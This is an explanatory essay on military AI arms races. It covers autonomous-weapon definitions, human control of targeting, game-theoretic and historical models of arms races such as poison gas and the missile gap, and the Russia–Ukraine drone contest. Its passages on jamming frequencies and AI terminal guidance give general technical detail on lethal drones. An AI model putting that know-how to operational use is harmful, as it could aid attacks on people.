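# Military AI arms races: how one power's use leads rivals to follow, and how that can escalate a war

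## What does it mean to militarise an AI system?

Military AI is any artificial intelligence system that armed forces use, from software that schedules spare parts to weapons that pick their own targets. To militarise an AI system is to put it to military use. Armed forces may commission a system for the purpose or adapt a commercial product, which may need little change. For example, a program that recognises vehicles in satellite photographs can count cars outside a shopping centre or tanks outside a city. The term describes how people use a system more than how they built it, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to judge how far a rival has militarised its AI.

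Armed forces have been handing parts of fighting over to machines for more than a century. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon policy staff, begin the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) with an "electric dog" of 1916, a machine that followed light. Its inventor, John Hays Hammond Jr., promised that the same technique would guide boats and torpedoes. By the Vietnam War, American bombs were steering themselves onto bridges that people had chosen. Software can now do more military jobs than before, and one general-purpose model can do several of them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American security agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, "without delay".

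### Four uses

The least dramatic military uses of AI are in analysis and logistics, such as sorting sensor data, translating intercepts, predicting which engine will fail and routing supplies. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe the growth of one analysis system, Ukraine's Delta, in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Volunteers designed Delta in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. It now takes in feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic detectors, as well as civilian reports sent through chatbots, and uses AI to analyse live video.

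Decision support for targeting goes a step further. The software recommends targets or actions, and people decide whether to proceed. The American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Horowitz and Kahn report that US Central Command has used it during Operation Epic Fury. Once people approve a target, they pass it to the operators of a weapon, which may or may not have autonomy of its own.

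An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, in service since the 1980s, is a shipboard gun that detects incoming threats and fires at them faster than any person could. It fits this definition, although people debating "killer robots" usually don't have it in mind.

The last use is command, where AI helps decide where a whole force's units go and when they attack or stop. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for battle management as well as targeting. In nuclear command, the nearest real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system that predates modern AI and entered service in the 1980s. By most accounts, it automated the judgement that the leaders were dead but left the launch to people. Once the leadership had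 switched it on in a crisis, its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If they detected both, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker.

Real systems often serve more than one of these uses. Delta also helps units keep their drones out of each other's way, which is a command function, and a targeting tool's recommendation can become an order if everyone who receives it treats it as one. Horowitz and Kahn instead classify uses by where they fall in an operation, separating the decision to begin it, the targeting process during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. A wrong decision to begin may start a war by mistake, a far greater harm than hitting the wrong truck with one weapon.

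### Who decides to fire

Discussions of human control usually refer to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a person *in* the loop, the machine attacks only after someone approves. With a person *on* the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a person *out of* the loop, no one acts after launch or activation.

The main American policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), has categories that match these forms fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The broader category of autonomous weapon system includes both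 supervised weapons and those that no one can override.

A person can count as being "in the loop" because of a choice they made some time before a weapon strikes. For example, a "fire and forget" missile may lock onto its target only after launch, and no one need be watching when it hits. The Pentagon still classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, and because tactics and procedures make it likely that only that target will be in front of the seeker when it switches on.

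Supervision has a similar weakness. A sailor beside a gun that fires faster than he can think can switch it off, but he can hardly review each shot. Approval can also become less careful if recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them. We can learn a person's role in the process from the three forms, but very little about how much that person knows or how much time he has.

American policy permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person in the loop. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before it enters service. The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against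 incoming missiles and other objects, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

There are signs of a move towards less direct human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). The doctrine describes current practice as human-in-the-loop but looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", meaning that humans would supervise actions rather than approve them. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

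The two statements are more or less compatible, since the new chapter is about the future and the official was speaking of the present. But the official's claim also depends on what counts as AI. A ship's defensive gun selects and strikes targets without a person choosing each one, so the claim holds only if the term AI excludes the older automation in such weapons.

### Why nobody agrees on the definition

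The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The states that discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, have worked from a similar definition. The *Rolling text* (2025), compiled by a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

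The Geneva wording includes two words that the Pentagon's omits, "lethal" and "identify". The Pentagon's directive also covers non-lethal force. An earlier Geneva draft had only "select and engage", and the addition of "identify" became one of the most debated issues of a week of talks in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin on the negotiations. If a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition, a state could argue that its drone falls outside it because a person or another machine identified the target. The American text leaves less room for that argument because its glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

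The two approaches agree that a drone is autonomous if its operator tells it to attack any tank in a valley. Under the Pentagon's directive, the operator has not selected the target, because a particular formation of tanks can be a specific target group but a model of tank cannot. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva group likewise said that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it determines for itself which objects to attack within a given class.

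The Geneva group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates. The document list of the UN disarmament office, UNODA, includes new suggestions from the chair on the defining paragraph dated 31 August. Whether that paragraph is a definition is open to dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft version a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. Horowitz and Kahn insist that the states have agreed on how to characterise the weapons but have not yet defined them.

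The American text may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No revised version appears to be public, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to compare. Advice on the revision differs. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) recommends tighter definitions within the existing scheme, because people routinely conflate its categories.

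Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum, though everyone wants it to be a yes-or-no property with an obvious technical sign. It is the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. Two people can both say "autonomous weapon" while one pictures a cruise missile that navigates without GPS and the other a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. According to Horowitz and Kahn, this confusion in part caused this year's public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" while the Pentagon used "autonomous weapon systems".

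This seems right as a description, since the naval gun and the tank-hunting drone are both autonomous under the directive but differ enormously in where they can go, how long they run and what they might hit by mistake. But rules also need a threshold. The Pentagon needs one to decide which weapons go to senior review, and a treaty would need one to define what it forbids. It is probably sensible to combine a threshold for which weapons the rules cover with duties that grow heavier as the machine's discretion grows. The directive already does a little of this through its exemptions.

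Bondar and Mande raise a different problem with the definition. They think the decision to strike is moving from the drone to software that directs many drones at once, so the definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. Horowitz and Kahn say flatly that decision-support systems are not weapons. The two positions are closer than they sound, because software falls outside Bondar and Mande's proposed definition as long as a person really does approve each target. Bondar and Mande also claim that any military software whose actions can lead to a kill would be covered, which is much broader than their own definition. The two positions conflict once the approval disappears or becomes a formality, since the software is then choosing the targets and a definition limited to the drone would not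 cover it.

Their paper also shows that even experts use these terms inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. Later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both claims can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something different from "true end-to-end autonomy". Anyone counting a rival's autonomous weapons will face the same ambiguity.

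### From a rival's weapon to a wider war

An arms race is a build-up in which each rival arms in response to the other, faster than it otherwise would. Two states that buy drones in the same year because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race, since neither is arming faster in response to the other.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a government intensifies or widens a conflict on purpose, for example by bombing a capital to force a surrender. It is inadvertent when a government intends an act but does not foresee its effect on the opponent. For example, a state might destroy a radar to protect its bombers, unaware that the enemy relies on the same radar for warning of nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when no authorised person intended the act, as when a patrol drone mistakes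 a coastguard vessel for a warship and fires.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. A multipolar conflict is a conflict or rivalry among three or more powers that can each act independently, so a move aimed at one may alarm another.

Together, these terms describe the chain of events that worries people about military AI. One power uses AI in war, or visibly prepares to, and its rivals imitate it. Eventually all the major forces have AI in their weapons, targeting and command. A crisis is then more likely to end in catastrophe, by any of the three routes.

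Each link in the chain could fail on its own. A state may adopt military AI because it is short of soldiers or because its own companies are selling it, with no rival in mind. Rivals may all arm without going to war with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for four decades, though at times only narrowly. If imitation, general militarisation and a real increase in danger each had a 70 per cent chance of following from the step before (figures chosen for illustration), the whole chain would hold about one time in three. That is still a high probability for something as serious as a catastrophic war, but it is far from inevitable.

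There is plenty of testimony for the first link, in which one power's use of military AI leads rivals to follow. The White House justified its memorandum of June 2026 partly by claiming that competitors had gone on deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it gave no details. In a targeting doctrine reviewed by Bloomberg, the Pentagon wrote that adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These statements show that officials cite rivals as a reason. They are poor evidence of what the rivals have built, or of whether Washington would have chosen differently without them, because officials who want a larger programme have a strong incentive to mention the enemy's.

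## Why would one state's use of a weapon lead its rivals to use it too?

A state can face pressure to copy a rival's weapon even when both states want only to be left alone. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they take similar steps.

A state often can't protect itself without threatening others, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), whereas a person can put bars on his windows without alarming anyone except criminals. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a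 superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring anyone closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German navy was directed against them, but that they often forgot their own fleet threatened German trade, whether they meant it to or not.

Leaders can't bind their successors, so even a state that trusts its neighbour's present government has to think about what the next one might do with the same ships.

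### A game with a threshold

Jervis explains the choice with a story from Rousseau. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and all eat well. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a poorer meal and leaves the others with nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to.

The table illustrates this with numbers for two states deciding whether to arm. It gives one state's payoffs, where higher is better. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

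| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks the rival will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so restraint is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain itself too.

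A state that sees a 70 per cent chance that its rival will hold back will hold back too, since its expected payoff is 3.1 from restraint and 2.7 from arming. If the rival then uses the weapon in a war against somebody else, the state may lower its estimate to 30 per cent. The expected payoff is now 1.9 from restraint and 2.3 from arming, so the state arms, although it still prefers mutual restraint. The rival sees this and has less reason to expect restraint in future, and each state can truthfully say that the other is arming.

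The 50 per cent threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If restraining alone is a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, a state needs to be 80 per cent confident before restraint is the better choice, and the state with 70 per cent confidence arms without any new provocation. Jervis argues that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can absorb a blow can wait to see what a rival does, and the Americans who debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

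The prisoner's dilemma, the other standard game, swaps the two highest payoffs, so that arming alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is now worth 1 + 2*p* and arming 2 + 2*p*. Arming is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so reassurance doesn't help. Both states arm and end up with 2, when they could have had 3. Restraint can still survive if they play repeatedly with no known end, because a state that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation later.

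A successful use of a weapon can move rivals into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather be the only one to have the weapon than live in a world where nobody has it. Before anyone has tried a weapon in battle, its value is uncertain, and a general who wants to spend money on it has to argue against generals who want something else. Seeing the weapon succeed settles part of that argument. So one use can make a rival both less confident of the user's restraint and more convinced of the weapon's value.

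Officials can also convince themselves that they must compete even when both sides could hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money for no gain but would avoid being much worse off, so the memorandum favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Officials who leave out that option will nearly always favour arming.

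### Richardson's equations

The game has a single round, but armaments build up over years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist better known for his work on weather forecasting, described the build-up with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of a state's existing arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions, which would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no arms.

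The race settles down only if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the two brakes together outweigh the two reactions. For example, it is stable if k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 10. If both states start with no arms, each has about 6.3 units after a year and 9.5 after three, and both level off at 10. At that point fear and grievance each push a state's arms up by 10 a year, and cost pulls them down by 20.

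If the grievances stay the same but the other numbers are swapped, so that k and l are 2 and a and b are 1, the equations predict growth without limit. Each state has about 17 units after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three. In practice states run out of money, reach an agreement or go to war, none of which is in the model.

The two cases call for different diplomacy. In the stable case, settling every grievance would eventually bring both arsenals down to zero, but in the runaway case it would only delay the buildup, because any arms left on either side would keep the race going.

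Richardson described his equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think, so they are a limited guide to what states will do. They also assume that each state knows what arms its rival has, but a government can only respond to its estimate. If one side consistently overestimates its rival's arms by a factor of m, its reaction coefficient is in effect m times as large. In the stable case above, the race would grow without limit instead of levelling off if one state overestimated its rival's arms more than fourfold, or if each overestimated the other's by just over a factor of two.

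### The missile gap

American intelligence made a larger error in the late 1950s. Politicians and the public believed in a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the intelligence agencies' estimates. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that there were 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high. The 1960 projection was therefore at least five times too large.

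Hardly any of this required dishonesty. The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building or where it was putting them. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed some. They reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there had been no deployment. This is true, but an analyst who relies on it can never find out that the missiles don't exist. In April 1960 an inter-agency working group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The official estimate was still much the same at the American presidential election that November.

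The analysts also assumed that the Soviet leaders wanted a large force as soon as possible, as the analysts would have in their place. According to the later American assessment, the Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. The revised estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), notes how hard they had tried to suggest great ICBM strength through propaganda. It also records a dissent from the head of Air Force intelligence, who still believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, partly because he took its aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial force. But a state may bluster because it is weak, and his reasoning would treat any hostile speech as evidence of missiles.

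It is harder to say how much arming resulted from the error. The CIA's history concludes that the estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis without causing it, since Sputnik and Soviet boasting had already caused alarm. Another CIA account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, describes how the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both struggled to make policy against what they believed was a growing Soviet advantage. They got a better count from aerial and satellite photography, which was possible because missile complexes are large enough to photograph.

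### Poison gas in the First World War

Poison gas is a better test than missiles of whether one state's use of a weapon leads its rivals to use it too. Armies used gas on each other in the First World War, then stopped, and fought the larger Second World War largely without it.

In a declaration at The Hague in 1899, states renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Every major power except the United States and Japan ratified it, according to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, but it applied only in wars among states that had joined, and it lapsed if an outsider entered the war. Still, the great powers all held limited stocks of chemical weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) reports that none of them made important use of these stocks in the first year of the war, though French and German troops had both tried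 irritants.

On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders and let about 149 tonnes of chlorine drift over the French and Canadian lines. Many defenders fled, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners but had not brought up enough reserves to go further. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria had worried that the Allies would respond with gas of their own and that the prevailing westerly wind would favour them. Two days after the attack, another German officer, Rudolf Binding, wrote in his diary that the world would first be furious and then copy them.

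Britain decided to copy Germany's use of gas in the First World War before anyone knew how useful the weapon was. According to the Canadian War Museum's *Canada and the First World War*, many people at the time feared that Germany had found a way to win the war. Sir John French, the British commander, told his government that precautions were not enough and that the most effective response was to use gas against the Germans. The cabinet needed several meetings to agree, but Britain went ahead without analysing how well gas worked.

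The British answered German gas with their own at Loos on 25 September 1915, using about 5,500 cylinders. Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded one of the attacking corps, had become convinced that the attack should not go ahead without gas. There was almost no wind. In some places the cloud helped the infantry advance, and in others it lingered around the British trenches. In the first three days the British suffered 2,639 casualties and seven deaths from their own gas. They fixed the faulty cylinder connections and kept using gas, and over the whole war they made about three times as many cloud attacks as the Germans did.

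France, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States also took up chemical weapons, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. How fast a country followed depended partly on its chemical industry. Russia suffered heavy gas attacks from May 1915 but needed more than a year to respond with its own gas because its industry was weak. On the Western Front, each side looked for better masks and for gases that would get through the enemy's. The belligerents used about 3,900 tons of gas in 1915 and about 65,000 in 1918. By the armistice, roughly half the German artillery's shells contained gas.

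Gas spread even though it never won the war for anyone. Some gas officers claimed that it could have been decisive in 1919, but they had careers and reputations invested in it. The British official history later judged that gas had achieved only local success and made war uncomfortable to no purpose. Proof that a weapon works helps it spread, but the spread of gas shows that fear of being the only side without it, together with anger at the side that used it first, can be enough.

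France and Britain were already preparing chemical options when Germany released chlorine at Ypres, so the German attack wasn't the only reason they turned to gas. The attack probably determined when the Allies began using lethal gas and removed most of their reasons for holding back, but they might have used it at some point in the war anyway.

The use of gas at Ypres also weakened the taboo against it. British soldiers who found gas disgusting could still say they had to play the enemy's dirty game, and one corporal asked why anyone should object to gas but not to bullets. Zanders (2025) reports in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that by 1920 a commission of officers advising the new League of Nations had called gas fundamentally cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods commonly employed", so long as armies used it only against combatants. Politicians were more sensitive to public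 disgust, and in 1925 they produced a stronger rule, the Geneva Protocol.

### A ban with a right to reply

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 prohibits using poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders infers from those words that the Protocol works as a contract, so if one party breaks it in a war, its opponent may reply with the same weapons. On this reading, it also does not protect colonies, insurgents or states that have not joined.

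Many governments attached formal reservations when they joined the Geneva Protocol. Under the usual wording, a state would observe the Protocol only towards other parties, and would stop observing it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. The list of parties that ProCon reproduces shows both conditions for the Soviet Union, which ratified in 1928, and Britain, which ratified in 1930. These reservations in effect made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement, according to *Geneva Protocol* by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI still lists reservations by China, India, Israel, North Korea and the United States, among others. But most states that made reservations have withdrawn them since the conventions of 1972 and 1993, which ban biological and chemical weapons. Parties to those conventions promise never to use such weapons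 under any circumstances.

A right to reply in kind is an exception to a ban on a weapon, but it also helps to sustain the ban by making first use less attractive. In the arming game, using a weapon alone is worth 3 only until the victim replies. If the victim can do so within days, the first user should expect to end up with 2, which makes mutual restraint, worth 4, even more attractive. Mutual restraint is also the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma version, where it is worth 3, if the period of advantage is short enough. When Germany used gas in 1915, however, it could expect to stay ahead for a while, because it had by far the strongest dye industry of the belligerents and faced troops without masks.

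In 1939, nobody could count on facing an enemy that was unable to retaliate with gas. The main powers in Europe went to war with gas masks and built up huge stocks of gas, but they hardly used it on the battlefield in nearly six years. Germany did use gas to murder people in its death camps, who had no means to retaliate.

Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for why gas was so little used in the Second World War, but not the only one. Many officers had been lukewarm about gas since 1918 because it depended on the weather, it slowed down the troops who used it, and masks had made it much less effective. The law may have mattered too, since *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925* notes that most major powers had ratified by the time of the war, though not the United States or Japan. Japan used gas in China from 1937, against an army with little ability to retaliate, which fits both the legal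 and retaliation explanations. But the United States was not bound either, and it did not use gas against Japan, so the treaty can't account for all of the restraint.

Even in that war, states copied one another's stockpiles, partly because each needed its own to deter the others. Use did not spread in the same way, because no state began using the weapons on a scale that called for retaliation. So a rival's weapons are likely to lead a state to acquire its own. Whether it uses them depends much more on whether the rival has used them first, and on whether a first user can expect to achieve much before the other side retaliates.

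Military AI resembles gas in 1915, when rivals copied its use, more than gas in 1939, when they held back. Soldiers could see a chlorine cloud coming and knew who had sent it. The victim of a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target, so he may not know that the enemy has let a program choose, or he may wrongly believe it has. Threatening to reply in kind also deters less when the weapon is software that helps its owner every day, whether or not the enemy has it too. A general who finds targets faster with AI loses some of his advantage when the enemy does the same, but he has no reason to go back to finding them slowly. Restraint like that of 1939 seems more plausible for a conspicuous form of attack that both sides would dread.

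## How have rival powers answered each other's military AI so far?

Russia and Ukraine have been responding to each other's drones since 2022, often within months and sometimes within days. Outsiders can follow many of these responses because soldiers publish video of their strikes and wreckage falls on both sides of the front. The United States and China aren't at war, and each judges the other's AI largely from parades, factories and arms deals, so it is much harder to tell which of their programmes respond to the other's and which would have existed anyway.

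### Jamming and the search for a way round it

The drone contest in Ukraine began with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which contained no AI. Pilots fly these small quadcopters using video goggles, originally for racing. Ukraine pioneered their use as flying bombs and Russia quickly copied it, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 (Molloy, 2026).

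FPV drones are vulnerable to jamming because they receive the pilot's commands and send back video by radio. A jammer that broadcasts noise on the right frequencies cuts off both. Portable Russian jammers protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, and larger ones cover much more ground, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Drone makers responded by changing frequencies. In 2023 most drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the available jammers could cover.

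Jamming still worked well. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports figures he collected during six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the team's sorties, and Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about did so in another 3 per cent.

One way to get around jamming is to let a drone finish its attack by itself. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russian forces began using image recognition for this on the Lancet-3, a small attack drone, in the second half of 2023. In February 2024 a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised an equivalent of the Lancet-3, and in March Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with the same kind of guidance. Savage's *Ukraine developing loitering munitions, autonomous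 UAV technology* describes both the Lancet alternative and the AI-enabled drones as ways to counter Russian jamming, so Ukraine was solving a problem of its own as well as copying a Russian weapon.

Neither Russia's nor Ukraine's early drone guidance was very good. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both countries turned to simpler methods.

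On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported Russian FPV drones that trailed a glass fibre about as thin as a hair. Commands and video travel along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam. Molloy writes that Ukrainians had copied the design a week later. But one of her interviewees worked for a company that had built its own version in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, so Ukraine evidently had the idea before it had affordable fibre. Ukraine copied the drone quickly, but the Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that the country was still racing to catch up with Russian production.

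The fibre spool is heavy and the line catches on trees. Jajcay reports that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, and that several pilots he knew resisted using fibre-optic drones. Soldiers can't jam these drones, so they try to shoot them down, and one of Molloy's interviewees describes a huge demand for hunting shotguns. Even so, by January 2026 both sides' fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. This was probably the clearest case of imitation in the drone war up to then, though it didn't involve AI.

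### How a drone holds its target without a pilot

Onboard guidance improved in the meantime. It is usually terminal guidance, in which software takes over for the last stretch of the flight. Bondar watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in which the pilot found a truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and a small computer on the drone took control.

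Two programs then work together. One tracks the truck by keeping a record of what was inside the square, searching each new video frame for the closest match near the last position, and moving the square there. The other flies the drone. If the square drifts to the right of the drone's heading, the program adjusts the motors until the square is back in line. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline, because the truck looks larger as the drone approaches and changes shape as it turns.

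At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres to its target in 30 seconds. A jammer at the target with a range of 300 metres would break the radio link for the last 18 of those seconds, when a pilot most needs to steer. If the drone has locked on before then, it can steer itself without the link, so jamming makes little difference.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the company's Lupynis drone, which uses the system for the last 500 metres. The pilot picked out an old car on a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The unarmed drone then flew itself to the car. Because a person chose the car, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

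The pilot still has to get the drone close enough to see a target. Russia learned to jam along the front line as well as around targets, so a drone might lose contact soon after launch. One common guidance kit, the VGI-9, partly solves this by letting the pilot set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed strip. The pilot can then look for a target.

Manufacturers disagree about how reliable the recognition is. Bondar reports that drones can recognise targets at an average of one kilometre in combat. In May 2025, after nearly two years of testing, a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Some of the gap may be due to cameras, since many FPV drones carry very cheap ones, but companies with a working product to sell also tend to quote their better results.

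### Hit rates and numbers

The figures most often quoted for terminal guidance come from Bondar's interviews. Drones with it hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it. Sources in several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but the figures are estimates from people who use or sell the drones, not results from a controlled trial. A hit means landing within a "reasonable" distance of the target, and it may disable a tank without destroying it.

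The improvement depends heavily on the pilot. Bondar also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without AI. Jajcay's team hit its targets on 43 per cent of the sorties it flew, or 20 to 30 per cent counting missions it had to decline.

His figures allow a rough check on the claim. If enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of sorties and 43 per cent hit, then about 62 per cent of the sorties that escaped enemy jamming were hits. A guidance kit that made enemy jamming harmless and changed nothing else would have raised the team's hit rate to about that level. To reach 70 or 80 per cent, it would also have had to make up for some of the pilots' mistakes and the bad radio reception near the ground, which is plausible because the kits are meant to do both. But the hit rate of a team like his would less than double, whereas an average pilot's might rise several times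 over. Both gains are far smaller than the one claimed by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, who told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective".

Few drones had this guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to 0.5 per cent of the roughly 2 million drones it produced that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half of its purchases in 2025. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Euromaidan Press' *33,000 AI strike kits will help Ukraine target Russia’s drones* describes a $50 million Pentagon contract for guidance kits. The 33,000 kits would equip fewer than one in a hundred of the FPV drones that Ukraine made in 2025.

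Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that by the middle of 2026 AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Short-range FPV drones began to get this guidance on a large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

One of these fixed-wing drones is the American-made Hornet. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Both claims rest on a single unnamed defence source. No overall figure for the share of drones with AI guidance in 2026 appears to be public. Hornets are a small part of Ukraine's total drone use, which was more than 200,000 drones of all kinds a month in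 2025.

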